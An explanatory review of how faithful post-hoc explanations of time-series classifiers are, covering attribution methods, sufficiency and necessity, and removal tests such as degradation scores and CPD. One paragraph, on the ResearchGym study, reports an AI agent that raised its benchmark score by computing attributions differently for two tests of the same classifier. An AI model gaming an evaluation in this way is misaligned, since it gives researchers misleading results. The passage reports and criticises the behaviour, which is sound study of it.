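# Faithfulness of Post-hoc Explanations for Time-Series Classifiers

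## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to a time-series classifier?

A time-series classifier assigns a label to a sequence of measurements taken in order. For example, a model trained on past electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, can label a new one normal or abnormal. Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks, and a doctor cannot read the reason for a label from their internal calculations. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanations, which account for a trained classifier's predictions without changing the classifier. Such an explanation might attribute the label to one stretch of the recording or to the width of one wave. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier uses to reach its prediction. Faithfulness is hard to check because people need an explanation only when they do not already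 know what the classifier uses.

### Series, classifiers and forms of explanation

*Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) represents a time series as a table of $m$ time steps by $d$ channels. A series is univariate if it has one channel, such as a single ECG lead, and multivariate if it has several. A full hospital ECG has twelve leads, which record the same heartbeat from different positions, and a diagnosis can depend on more than one of them. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of right bundle branch block, a conduction fault with characteristic patterns in leads V1 and V6.

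The classifier turns the table into one probability per class, for instance 0.92 for abnormal and 0.08 for normal, and predicts the class with the highest probability. A classifier is called a black box when the explanation method only submits series to it and reads the outputs, without using its weights or internal signals.

Post-hoc explanations take three forms. An attribution scores how much each time step in each channel contributed to the prediction. A mask is a coarser attribution that only marks each step as relevant or irrelevant, as in "the label came from steps 60 to 85". A concept explanation uses units larger than a time step, such as a trend or a wave shape, as in "abnormal, because the main spike is too wide". A counterfactual is a changed version of the input for which the classifier gives a different prediction. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026)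 gives the example of a heart-rate series that a model labels "at risk" but would have labelled normal if one spike had been slightly lower.

These forms can be combined. *ConceptCF* (2026), for example, states counterfactuals in terms of concepts. Attribution is still the default. Peter and colleagues counted 51 explanation methods in six software packages that support time series. Of these, 41 use gradients or perturb the input, the two usual ways to compute an attribution, and only four produce counterfactuals.

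### Four ways to compute an attribution

The attribution that takes the least computation is the gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value. It measures how fast the score changes as that value changes slightly, so it can miss an input's importance where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with a single input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output to 0.

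Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence. The method follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled. For time step $t$ and channel $c$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,c}(x) = (x_{t,c}-x'_{t,c})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,c}}\,d\alpha,$$

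where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the single-input network with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is therefore 1/2, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output. This holds in general: the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property known as completeness. For time series the usual baseline is all zeros, as Jang, Kim and Yang note in *TIMING* (2025).

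Occlusion replaces a stretch of the series with a reference value, runs the classifier again and scores the stretch by how much the output drops, so it needs no derivatives.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on them a widely used framework called SHAP. Here the players are parts of the series. Add the parts one at a time in random order, with replacement values standing in for those still missing, and record how much the output changes when part $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all orders:

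$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parts ahead of $i$ in order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. An exact calculation takes $2^n$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible for more than 20 features. A heartbeat of 1.5 seconds at 125 readings per second has about 187 values, so users sample some of the orders or group neighbouring steps into segments. Occlusion and Shapley values need only the model's outputs, while the gradient and Integrated Gradients need access to the network's derivatives.

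Attribution methods can disagree even when none of them contains an error. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input, whereas Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, because each one fixes what "absence" means and what to compare with. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) shows such a disagreement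 for time series, with two gradient-based methods producing different heat maps for one classifier and one sensor recording.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. A cardiologist's preference for a heat map that marks the waves a cardiologist would look at measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees it with a prediction of reoffending, because the judge will act on it. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. The tests should also not use human-provided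 correct answers, because a method must be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

An ECG classifier shows how much the two properties can differ. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to sort single heartbeats into five categories, with 95.3 percent accuracy. They explained its predictions with a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the network, layer by layer. For a normal beat, the scores over time suggested that the network relied on the QRS complex, the sharp spike that accompanies the contraction of the main chambers, which a cardiologist would find reasonable. When the team converted the same scores into frequencies, much of the relevance landed on frequency zero, which is the mean of the signal. Cardiologists don't use the mean as a feature, yet it had the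 highest relevance in 44.3 percent of test beats.

The ECG result rests on relevance scores alone, which could be wrong. A companion experiment on recordings of spoken digits also tested the classifier's behaviour directly. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to every "zero" in the training data and confirmed that the resulting classifier labelled 98 percent of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. The frequency explanation put the relevance below 50 Hz, where the noise was. A second classifier, trained on clean recordings, was about as accurate, at roughly 94 percent. The two models used different evidence, which their accuracy did not reveal, so a faithful method has to give different explanations for them.

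A faithful explanation of a bad classifier should therefore point to the wrong evidence. Someone who marks such an explanation down for missing the QRS complex is judging the classifier rather than the explanation. Jang and colleagues raise a related objection to tests that delete the highest-ranked parts of a series and measure the loss of accuracy. If the classifier has learned a spurious pattern, deleting it can increase accuracy.

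Agreement with a textbook is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022) reports that a network's relevance scores matched diagnostic criteria. For example, a clearly visible P-wave, the small bump before the main spike, counted against atrial fibrillation. The paper concludes that the network learned textbook cardiology, though it grants that the approach gives no absolute certainty. But an unfaithful method that tends to highlight prominent waves might have produced much the same picture. The paper's analysis of the network's errors is stronger evidence, because there the relevance moved away from the diagnostic features to bursts of noise, which textbook criteria would not have suggested.

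Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions. For time series, the usual proxy is the removal test, which replaces parts of the series in the order an explanation ranks them and records how the prediction changes.

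### Sufficiency and necessity

Most of these proxies are based on two simpler notions. A part of the input is sufficient if keeping only that part preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction.

Consider a series of ten steps with two bumps, $x=(0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0,0)$. Let $a$ be the average of steps 3 and 4, and $b$ the average of steps 7 and 8. Setting a bump's steps to zero removes it, and the baseline for the attributions is a series of zeros. One classifier follows an OR rule, $a+b-ab$, and outputs 1 when at least one bump is present. Another follows an AND rule, $ab$, and outputs 1 only when both are present.

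| | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both bumps | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one bump | 1 | 0 |
| Output with no bump | 0 | 0 |
| Is each bump sufficient? | yes | no |
| Is each bump necessary? | no | yes |
| Gradient, per bump | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion, per bump | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, per bump | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, per bump | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assign 1/2 to each bump under both OR and AND. They locate the evidence correctly. But removing one bump leaves the output at 1 under OR and reduces it to 0 under AND, so a user who took 1/2 to mean that the output would halve would be wrong in both cases. Occlusion and the gradient give different results for the two rules, but under OR they assign zero to both bumps, even though the classifier uses nothing else.

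*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity precisely. For a set of features $S$, let $f_S(x)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others are drawn from a reference distribution. The set is sufficient to within $\epsilon$ if $f_S(x)$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$. It is necessary to within $\epsilon$ if replacing the features in $S$ and keeping the others brings the average output within $\epsilon$ of $f_\emptyset(x)$, the average output when no feature keeps its value. This definition of necessity is stricter than only requiring the prediction to change, because the remaining features must carry almost no information.

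The paper mainly warns that a small sufficient set can leave out important features. Under the OR rule, for example, a mask over the first bump alone perfectly preserves the prediction but omits the second bump. Requiring both sufficiency and necessity, as the paper proposes, leads to a mask over both bumps. That mask passes both tests under either rule, so it doesn't show which rule the classifier uses. Telling the rules apart requires testing the bumps separately and together. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) therefore evaluates subsets of features to catch interactions that tests of single features miss. Its measures are probabilities, so a feature can be sufficient or necessary to a degree.

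Necessity and sufficiency also connect attributions with counterfactuals. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests whether a feature is necessary by searching for counterfactuals that change only that feature. To test sufficiency, it holds the feature fixed and lets all the others vary. In the toy series, flattening one bump produces a counterfactual under AND, but both bumps must be flattened under OR.

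### Why time series are harder than images

The toy example works because its maker knows where the evidence is and that zero means nothing is there. With real series, we know neither. Even a casual check by eye is difficult, because, as Theissler and colleagues point out, anyone can judge an explanation that identifies a rooster by its comb, but a time series often means little without specialist knowledge.

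Neighbouring values also depend on one another. Schlegel and Seidl note that changing one time step may require matching changes at others to keep the series realistic. Otherwise, an altered ECG, for example, may have an abrupt peak that no heart would produce. Occlusion and Shapley values rely on such altered series, and *EXCODER* (2026) warns that perturbations which disrupt temporal dependencies can make explanations unreliable. The classifier may not have been trained on anything similar, so its output on these off-distribution inputs may mean little. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem. Jang and colleagues observe that, with a zero baseline, every point on the path is a scaled-down copy of the whole series, which may itself be unlike the training data. Scaling also preserves the relations between values, so the method never tests how the classifier responds when a temporal pattern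 breaks.

Time series also have no natural value to stand for a removed one. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, consider recordings of household electricity use, where zero originally means that an appliance is off. Researchers commonly rescale each series to a mean of zero before training, after which zero means average consumption. In an ECG, inactivity appears as a nearly constant value that need not be zero. Since sufficiency, necessity and three of the four attribution methods all depend on a replacement value or baseline, this choice can alter the answer. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product $x_1x_2$, a small version of the AND rule. At the input $(1,1)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ splits the credit evenly, while a baseline of $(1,0)$ gives all of it to $x_2$. For signals such as ECGs, Rezaei and Liu propose computing the attribution on the differences between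 successive values, so that a constant stretch becomes a run of zeros. In their ECG example, the scores then concentrate on the heartbeat.

Finally, the evidence may not be at any particular point in the series. Vielhaben and colleagues mention a model that classifies a pure sine wave by its frequency. No peak matters more than another, so a heat map over time isn't useful. Trends cause a similar problem. In a synthetic dataset of Rezaei and Liu's, large slow fluctuations obscured the small pattern that defined the class, and occlusion failed on the raw values but located the pattern in the differences. Peter and colleagues trained a classifier to tell female from male speakers and examined one recording of each. The relevance was scattered across the signal's peaks over time, but over frequency it was concentrated in the ranges of fundamental pitch for female voices (roughly 165 to 255 Hz)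 and male voices (roughly 90 to 155 Hz). Of the 51 methods they catalogued, only the one that Vielhaben and colleagues applied to heartbeats can produce a frequency explanation for a time series, and it was designed for a single channel.

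## How do removal tests score an explanation?

A removal test checks an attribution by replacing parts of the input and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. If the attribution ranks steps 60 to 85 of a series highest, replacing those steps should change the output, and replacing other steps should change it little. Researchers first used this test on images, by replacing pixels, and later applied it to time series. It requires only a trained classifier and a way to query it, so it can be used when the correct explanation is unknown.

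### The two curves

Baer and colleagues set out the procedure in a form that most later work shares:

1. Rank the time steps by their attribution, from most to least relevant.
2. Replace the top-ranked steps with an uninformative value such as zero, query the classifier, and note its probability for the class it first predicted.
3. Replace the next steps as well and query again, until a chosen share of the series is gone. The noted probabilities form the most-relevant-first curve.
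4. Restore the series and start from the bottom of the ranking. This gives the least-relevant-first curve.

In their own experiments they replaced 2 percent of the series at a time and stopped at half.

The second curve is a control. Some replacement values upset a classifier wherever they land, so a steep drop in the most-relevant-first curve may have little to do with the ranking. If the least-relevant-first curve drops just as steeply, the ranking has told us nothing. The degradation score is therefore the mean gap between the curves,

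$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{least}}-q_i^{\text{most}}\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of replacement rounds and $q_i$ is the probability of the originally predicted class after round $i$. It runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the top-ranked steps matter more than the bottom-ranked ones, zero means that the order makes no difference, and a negative score means that the ranking is closer to backwards.

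Suppose a classifier gives a series of five steps a probability of 0.9. Step 3 contributes 0.5 of this, step 4 contributes 0.3, and the other steps contribute nothing. The probability is 0.1 when all five steps are removed. A correct ranking of the steps is 3, 4, 1, 2, 5.

| Steps replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Least relevant first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
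| Gap | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 2.6, so the score is 2.6/5 = 0.52. A ranking that puts step 3 first but step 4 last scores 0.16, and the correct ranking reversed scores −0.52.

No ranking of this series can score above 0.52, so a perfect explanation may score well below 1. The score also depends on when the test stops, and the same correct ranking would have scored 0.65 after two rounds. Degradation scores are useful for comparing explanations of one classifier on the same data under the same settings, but much less useful for comparing explanations across classifiers.

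Baer and colleagues found that occlusion, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based method related to Shapley values tended to score highest across four datasets and two convolutional networks. The plain gradient often scored near zero or below, no better than a random order.

### Probabilities, labels or accuracy

The curves above record a probability. A simpler test records only whether the predicted label flips, but with two classes this ignores a drop from 0.95 to 0.52 and counts one from 0.52 to 0.49. Schlegel and Keim (2023) make this objection in *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* and combine the flip with the change in all the class probabilities. Their indicator also rewards an altered series that stays close to the original and an attribution that differs from the original one. Users can weight these four parts as they like, but two methods can reach the same total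 for quite different reasons.

The earliest removal tests on time series measured the loss of accuracy against the true labels, which is misleading when the classifier relies on a spurious pattern. Suppose the classifier wrongly calls ten normal heartbeats abnormal because each contains a burst of noise. Replacing the burst corrects all ten predictions, so accuracy rises, and an explanation that correctly identified the burst scores worse than one that pointed to an irrelevant wave. The score depends on how the evidence relates to the true labels, which is a fact about the data. Comparing each new prediction with the classifier's original prediction avoids this problem, since all ten predictions change.

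A metric's name doesn't always show what it compares. Jang and colleagues report an "accuracy" that doesn't use the true labels. It is the share of the classifier's original predictions that stay the same after the replacement, so a lower figure is better.

### Removing the evidence or keeping only the evidence

A test can also start from a fixed set $S$ of top-ranked steps and query the classifier once. The remove-only version, comprehensiveness, replaces $S$. The keep-only version, sufficiency, replaces everything else:

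$$\mathrm{comp}(S)=f(x)-f(x_{\text{without }S}),\qquad \mathrm{suff}(S)=f(x)-f(x_{\text{only }S}).$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, because the formula measures what the classifier loses, a low value for sufficiency.

Keep-only and remove-only tests can give the same explanation opposite scores. An explanation that marks only one bump in the two-bump series from the previous section gets a perfect keep-only score and the worst possible remove-only score under the OR rule, and the reverse under the AND rule. The degradation score uses both kinds of test, because each point on the least-relevant-first curve is a keep-only test. For example, removing the bottom 40 percent keeps only the top 60 percent.

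*TimeSliver* (2026), which presents a classifier with built-in attributions, favours keep-only tests for time series because the evidence is often spread over many steps, so removing a few leaves much of it in place. Its test sets everything outside the top-ranked share to zero in both the training and the test series, retrains the model and measures its accuracy. Retraining lets the model adapt to the zeros, but the accuracy then belongs to a new model and relies on true labels. It therefore shows how much the kept steps reveal about the class, which may not be what the original model used. A separate test for steps with negative attributions replaces the most negative 2 or 5 percent, which should raise the probability of the predicted class.

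### Replacement values

Every version of the test has to put something in the gap. The common choices are:

| Kind | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Constant | zero, or another fixed number |
| Average | mean of the series, of a short window around the step, or of the whole dataset |
| Extreme | highest or lowest value in the dataset, or a value beyond that range |
| Noise | random draws that match the mean and spread of the series, or its range |
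| Transformation | the value with its sign flipped, or subtracted from the series maximum |
| Borrowed | the value at the same place in another training series |

Zero and the mean remain standard replacement values for removed points, for example in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026). On many benchmarks the two are identical. The UCR archive, the main public collection of time-series datasets, supplies series already rescaled to a mean of zero, so the zero and mean columns in a results table can report the same test.

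*A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023), an older study, gives an idea of how much the choice of replacement matters. Schlegel and Keim tried 16 replacement strategies, nine for single time steps and seven for stretches a tenth as long as the series. They applied seven attribution methods to convolutional networks trained on three UCR datasets, replaced up to three quarters of each series, and counted how many predicted labels changed.

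Baer and colleagues write that, on most datasets, no more than about 60 percent of samples changed label. The published counts fit that summary for only one dataset, FordA, where the best combination flipped 2,088 of 3,601 labels, or 58 percent. On FordB, most combinations flipped about 49 percent, but one flipped 95 percent. On ElectricDevices, the best combination flipped all but 20 of 8,926 labels.

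On FordA, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, flipped the same number of labels, 1,743, under 12 of the 16 strategies. This is probably because replacement pushed nearly every series into one class, so series already in that class kept their labels. The next section covers these class effects.

The best attribution method also changed with the replacement value. When Schlegel and Keim replaced single steps of FordA with zero, occlusion caused the most flips, at 2,029, while the other six methods caused between 1,743 and 1,746. When they replaced stretches with a value below the range of the data, the plain gradient caused the most, at 2,088, and occlusion dropped to 1,639. Many of those flips came only after a large part of the series had been replaced. Schlegel and Keim liken that replacement to an adversarial attack, which is weak evidence of how the network handles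 real data. They advise never relying on a single strategy.

### When contributions cancel

The tests so far rely on important steps supporting the prediction, but some important steps oppose it. Suppose a two-class classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.6. Value A of the series raises this probability by 0.3, value B lowers it by 0.3, and values C and D have no effect. An explanation that ranks A and B first is correct, but replacing both leaves the probability at 0.6, just as replacing C and D would.

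Jang and colleagues argue that this cancelling has distorted comparisons between methods. An explanation can do well simply by collecting values that all push the same way, even if each push is weak. Their remedy is to replace values one at a time and add up the sizes of the changes. Let $F(x)$ be the list of all class probabilities and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ the series after replacing the $k$ values with the largest attributions, ignoring sign. Cumulative Prediction Difference is

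$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow})-F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\rVert_1,$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of absolute changes over the classes. Cumulative Prediction Preservation (CPP) is the same sum for $x_k^{\downarrow}$, which replaces the values with the smallest attributions first. A good explanation has a high CPD and a low CPP.

| Replaced so far | Probability of predicted class | Overall change in that probability | CPD |
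|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

Each step of 0.3 counts as 0.6 because the other class also changes by 0.3. The correct ranking has a CPD of 1.2 and, after two replacements from the bottom, a CPP of 0. A ranking that starts with C and D has a CPD of 0 and a CPP of 1.2.

Jang and colleagues applied the measure to MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Their classifier, a small recurrent network, predicted death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data with 32 measurements per hour. Of the methods in the table below, Extrmask and ContraLSP fit a mask to the series. TimeX++, which a later section describes, is a learned explainer, a network trained to produce explanations. TIMING is Jang and colleagues' own method.

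| Method | Predictions that survive replacing 10% of values (lower is better) | CPD over the first 50 values (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |

Unsigned Integrated Gradients and TimeX++ score almost the same on the usual test, at 0.974 and 0.991, but their CPDs differ by a factor of more than twelve. CPD adds up the size of the prediction change at each step, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel. The CPD of 0.027 for TimeX++ therefore means that removing its 50 top-ranked values barely moved the prediction in either direction.

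The two rows for Integrated Gradients use identical attributions, but the unsigned version ranks them by size, while the signed version starts with those that most support the prediction. Signed ranking flips far more labels and has the lower CPD. Both orders are valid, but signed ranking finds what supports this prediction and unsigned ranking finds what the classifier responds to. A table that mixes signed and unsigned methods is therefore partly comparing rankings with different purposes.

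The older metrics also rank a different method first. When Jang and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the values at once, Extrmask's comprehensiveness was 0.234, against 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and 0.004 for TIMING. They reply that Extrmask and ContraLSP tend to assign zero to values that oppose the prediction, and that replacing the values these methods rank lowest still changes the output considerably, which gives them a poor CPP. This is a fair criticism of a method that claims to find everything the classifier uses, but it matters less to a user who only wants the evidence supporting the prediction.

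### How TIMING changes Integrated Gradients

Instead of scaling the whole series down to zero together, as Integrated Gradients does, TIMING scales down only part of it at a time and holds randomly chosen segments at their recorded values:

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,c}(x)=\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[x_{t,c}\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\alpha (M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,c}}\,d\alpha\;\middle|\;M_{t,c}=1\right].$$

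The mask $M$ is 1 where the path scales a value and 0 where it holds the value fixed, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The average runs over random masks that scale the value being scored. Points on the path stay closer to the real series, which should make off-distribution inputs less of a problem. To save time, the method draws a new mask at each point of a single path instead of following many paths.

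For the two-bump classifiers, Integrated Gradients assigns 1/2 to each bump under both rules. Suppose instead that, of the masks that scale one bump, half leave the other intact and half scale both. When the other bump is intact, the scaled bump gets an attribution of 1 under AND, because the output depends on it entirely, and 0 under OR, because the output no longer needs it. Averaging over all these masks gives each bump 3/4 under AND and 1/4 under OR, so the method can distinguish the rules. But the attributions now add up to 1.5 under AND and 0.5 under OR, although the output changes by 1 in both cases. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING does not satisfy completeness.

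On MIMIC-III the improvement is modest. With zero as the replacement value, CPD over 50 values is 0.342 for Integrated Gradients, between 0.350 and 0.354 when the method holds random single values, and 0.366 when it holds segments. With the mean as the replacement value, the corresponding figures are 0.172, about 0.175 and 0.177. The standard errors are about 0.021 and 0.011 respectively, at least as large as most of these differences.

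The next table gives CPD with zero replacement on all six real datasets, after replacing 10 percent of the values.

| Dataset and task | Integrated Gradients | TIMING | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, death in hospital | 0.549 ± 0.039 | 0.597 ± 0.037 | 0.074 |
| PAM, activity from body sensors | 0.573 ± 0.022 | 0.602 ± 0.033 | 0.070 |
| Boiler, valve faults | 0.752 ± 0.013 | 1.578 ± 0.085 | 0.208 |
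| Epilepsy, seizures in brain recordings | 0.054 ± 0.004 | 0.060 ± 0.005 | 0.032 |
| Wafer, faults in chip production | 0.500 ± 0.017 | 0.674 ± 0.014 | 0.000 |
| Freezer, which of two appliances | 0.405 ± 0.111 | 0.409 ± 0.109 | 0.216 |

TIMING has the top score on every dataset, but its lead over Integrated Gradients is clearly larger than the standard errors only on Boiler and Wafer. With mean replacement, TIMING scores 1.259 on Boiler and Integrated Gradients scores 0.759, while on MIMIC-III TIMING ties with a Shapley-based method at 0.250. The evidence that Integrated Gradients beats TimeX++ on this measure is much stronger than the evidence that TIMING beats Integrated Gradients.

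TIMING, Integrated Gradients and TimeX++ rank in the same order for other classifiers on MIMIC-III. Their CPDs over 50 values are 0.109, 0.103 and 0.029 on a Transformer, and 1.173, 0.925 and 0.329 on a convolutional network. ContraLSP has the lowest CPD of the eight methods compared on the convolutional network, 0.132, but replacing the 20 percent of values it ranks highest flips about 42 percent of predictions, far more than with any other method.

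Jang and colleagues also used synthetic data in which they knew which channel set the label at each moment. On one such dataset, ContraLSP recovered more of the known locations than TIMING (area under the recall curve of 0.851 against 0.434), but TIMING had the higher CPD (0.208 against 0.158). Jang and colleagues consider CPD the better guide because a classifier may not use the evidence that the data's designer intended.

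### Objections to the cumulative score

Adding up the size of every change in probability stops increases and decreases from cancelling, but it makes the score sensitive to the path. Fifty replacements that move a probability alternately up and down by 0.02 give a two-class CPD of 2.0, the same as a single replacement that takes the probability from 1 to 0. If a classifier's output fluctuates as the series becomes more ragged, those fluctuations count as importance.

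Jang and colleagues warn that alternating between supporting and opposing values can inflate the score, because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. Suppose that two values each add 3 to the log-odds of the predicted class and two each subtract 3, so that the probability starts at 0.5. Replacing both supporting values first lowers it to 0.05 and then almost to 0, so the second replacement changes it little. Replacing the two opposing values then returns it to 0.5, for a CPD of about 2.0. Replacing the same four values in alternation moves the probability between 0.5 and 0.05 four times, for a CPD of about 3.6. All four attributions are equal in size, so both orders are valid rankings. Jang and colleagues ask users not to exploit the signs in this way, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

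In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) checked that TIMING's code came close to its published results, removed the method from the code, and gave the rest to an AI agent built on GPT-5 with instructions to beat the remaining methods. Across three runs on PAM, the agent's best score with mean replacement was 0.589, well above TIMING's 0.463. Its best score with zero replacement was 0.525, below both TIMING's 0.602 and the 0.573 of ordinary Integrated Gradients. In the run that reached 0.589, the agent computed attributions differently for the two tests. Both tests used the same classifier, so there was no reason for a faithful explanation to change between them.

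## When do removal tests mislead, and can they be repaired?

Removal tests use a change in the classifier's output as a sign that evidence was removed. But the output can change because the altered series is unlike anything in the training data, and it can stay the same because the replacement value itself looks like the predicted class. Researchers have tried to repair the test by retraining the classifier, training it on damaged series from the start, fine-tuning a copy, or filling the gaps with generated data. Several of these repairs test a different classifier from the original.

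### Damage that looks like lost evidence

Suppose a classifier trained on intact ECGs receives one in which zeros replace part of a heartbeat, and the predicted probability of "abnormal" falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The zeros may have covered the evidence, or the output may mean little because no training example contained two sudden jumps in mid-beat. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* calls such off-distribution inputs a critical flaw of methods that mask or replace parts of a series.

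In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) masked randomly chosen values in Boiler, the dataset of valve faults. A recurrent network's accuracy fell from 80.1 percent to 67.8 percent with 5 percent of the values masked, and to 61.5 percent with 10 percent masked. A random 5 percent is unlikely to contain most of the evidence, so much of the loss probably came from masking's disruption of the input rather than from missing evidence. A recurrent network that classifies the sentiment of sentences lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy with 10 percent of its input masked. Zheng and colleagues also found that a plain removal test sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

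The degradation score uses the least-relevant-first curve to control for damage, but this works only if both orders of removal do equal damage, which they often don't. In an ECG, the bottom-ranked steps tend to lie on the flat stretches between beats, where putting in a zero changes almost nothing, while the top-ranked steps tend to lie on peaks, where a zero creates a large jump. A ranking that sorted the steps by their distance from zero, without using the classifier, could therefore get a positive score.

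### Replacement values that resemble a class

If a classifier has learned that long flat stretches mean "normal", replacing parts of a normal heartbeat with zeros makes the heartbeat look even more normal to the classifier, no matter how good the explanation is. Baer and colleagues looked for such class-dependent effects in four of the largest UCR datasets. FordA and FordB contain measurements from a car subsystem, some with a particular anomaly. The other two are Wafer, the chip-production dataset, and ElectricDevices, which has seven classes of appliance. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset. Test accuracies ranged from about 70 percent on ElectricDevices to over 99 percent on Wafer.

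They explained 300 test series per class with five attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and occlusion. They computed degradation scores with six replacement strategies: zero, a local mean, normal noise, uniform noise, the original value with its sign flipped, and the series maximum minus the original value. They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2, which are within two standard deviations of the mean in these rescaled series.

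An average over all series can hide a class for which the test doesn't work. Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for differences between classes:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c=\overline{\mathrm{DS}}-\alpha\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\tfrac12\,\big|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1-\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\big|.$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}$ is the mean degradation score over all series, the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the means of the two classes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the paper's worked example, class 1 scores a perfect 1 and class 0 scores 0, so the mean of 0.5 looks moderately good. With $\alpha=1$, the penalty is also 0.5, and the adjusted score is 0. With more than two classes, $\Delta$ is half the average difference over all pairs of classes.

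When both classes have the same number of series, the adjusted score with $\alpha=1$ is the mean of the worse class, so we can calculate both class means from the published scores. The table shows these means for occlusion, using whichever of the six strategies gave the highest average.

| Dataset and classifier | Best strategy on average | Mean score | Adjusted score | Better class | Worse class |
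|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, ResNet | zero | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.005 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 | −0.001 |
| FordB, ResNet | local mean | 0.062 | 0.010 | 0.114 | 0.010 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | normal noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 | 0.026 |
| Wafer, ResNet | local mean | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.620 | 0.038 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 | 0.016 |
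| ElectricDevices, ResNet | local mean | 0.272 | 0.219 | – | – |
| ElectricDevices, InceptionTime | local mean | 0.290 | 0.229 | – | – |

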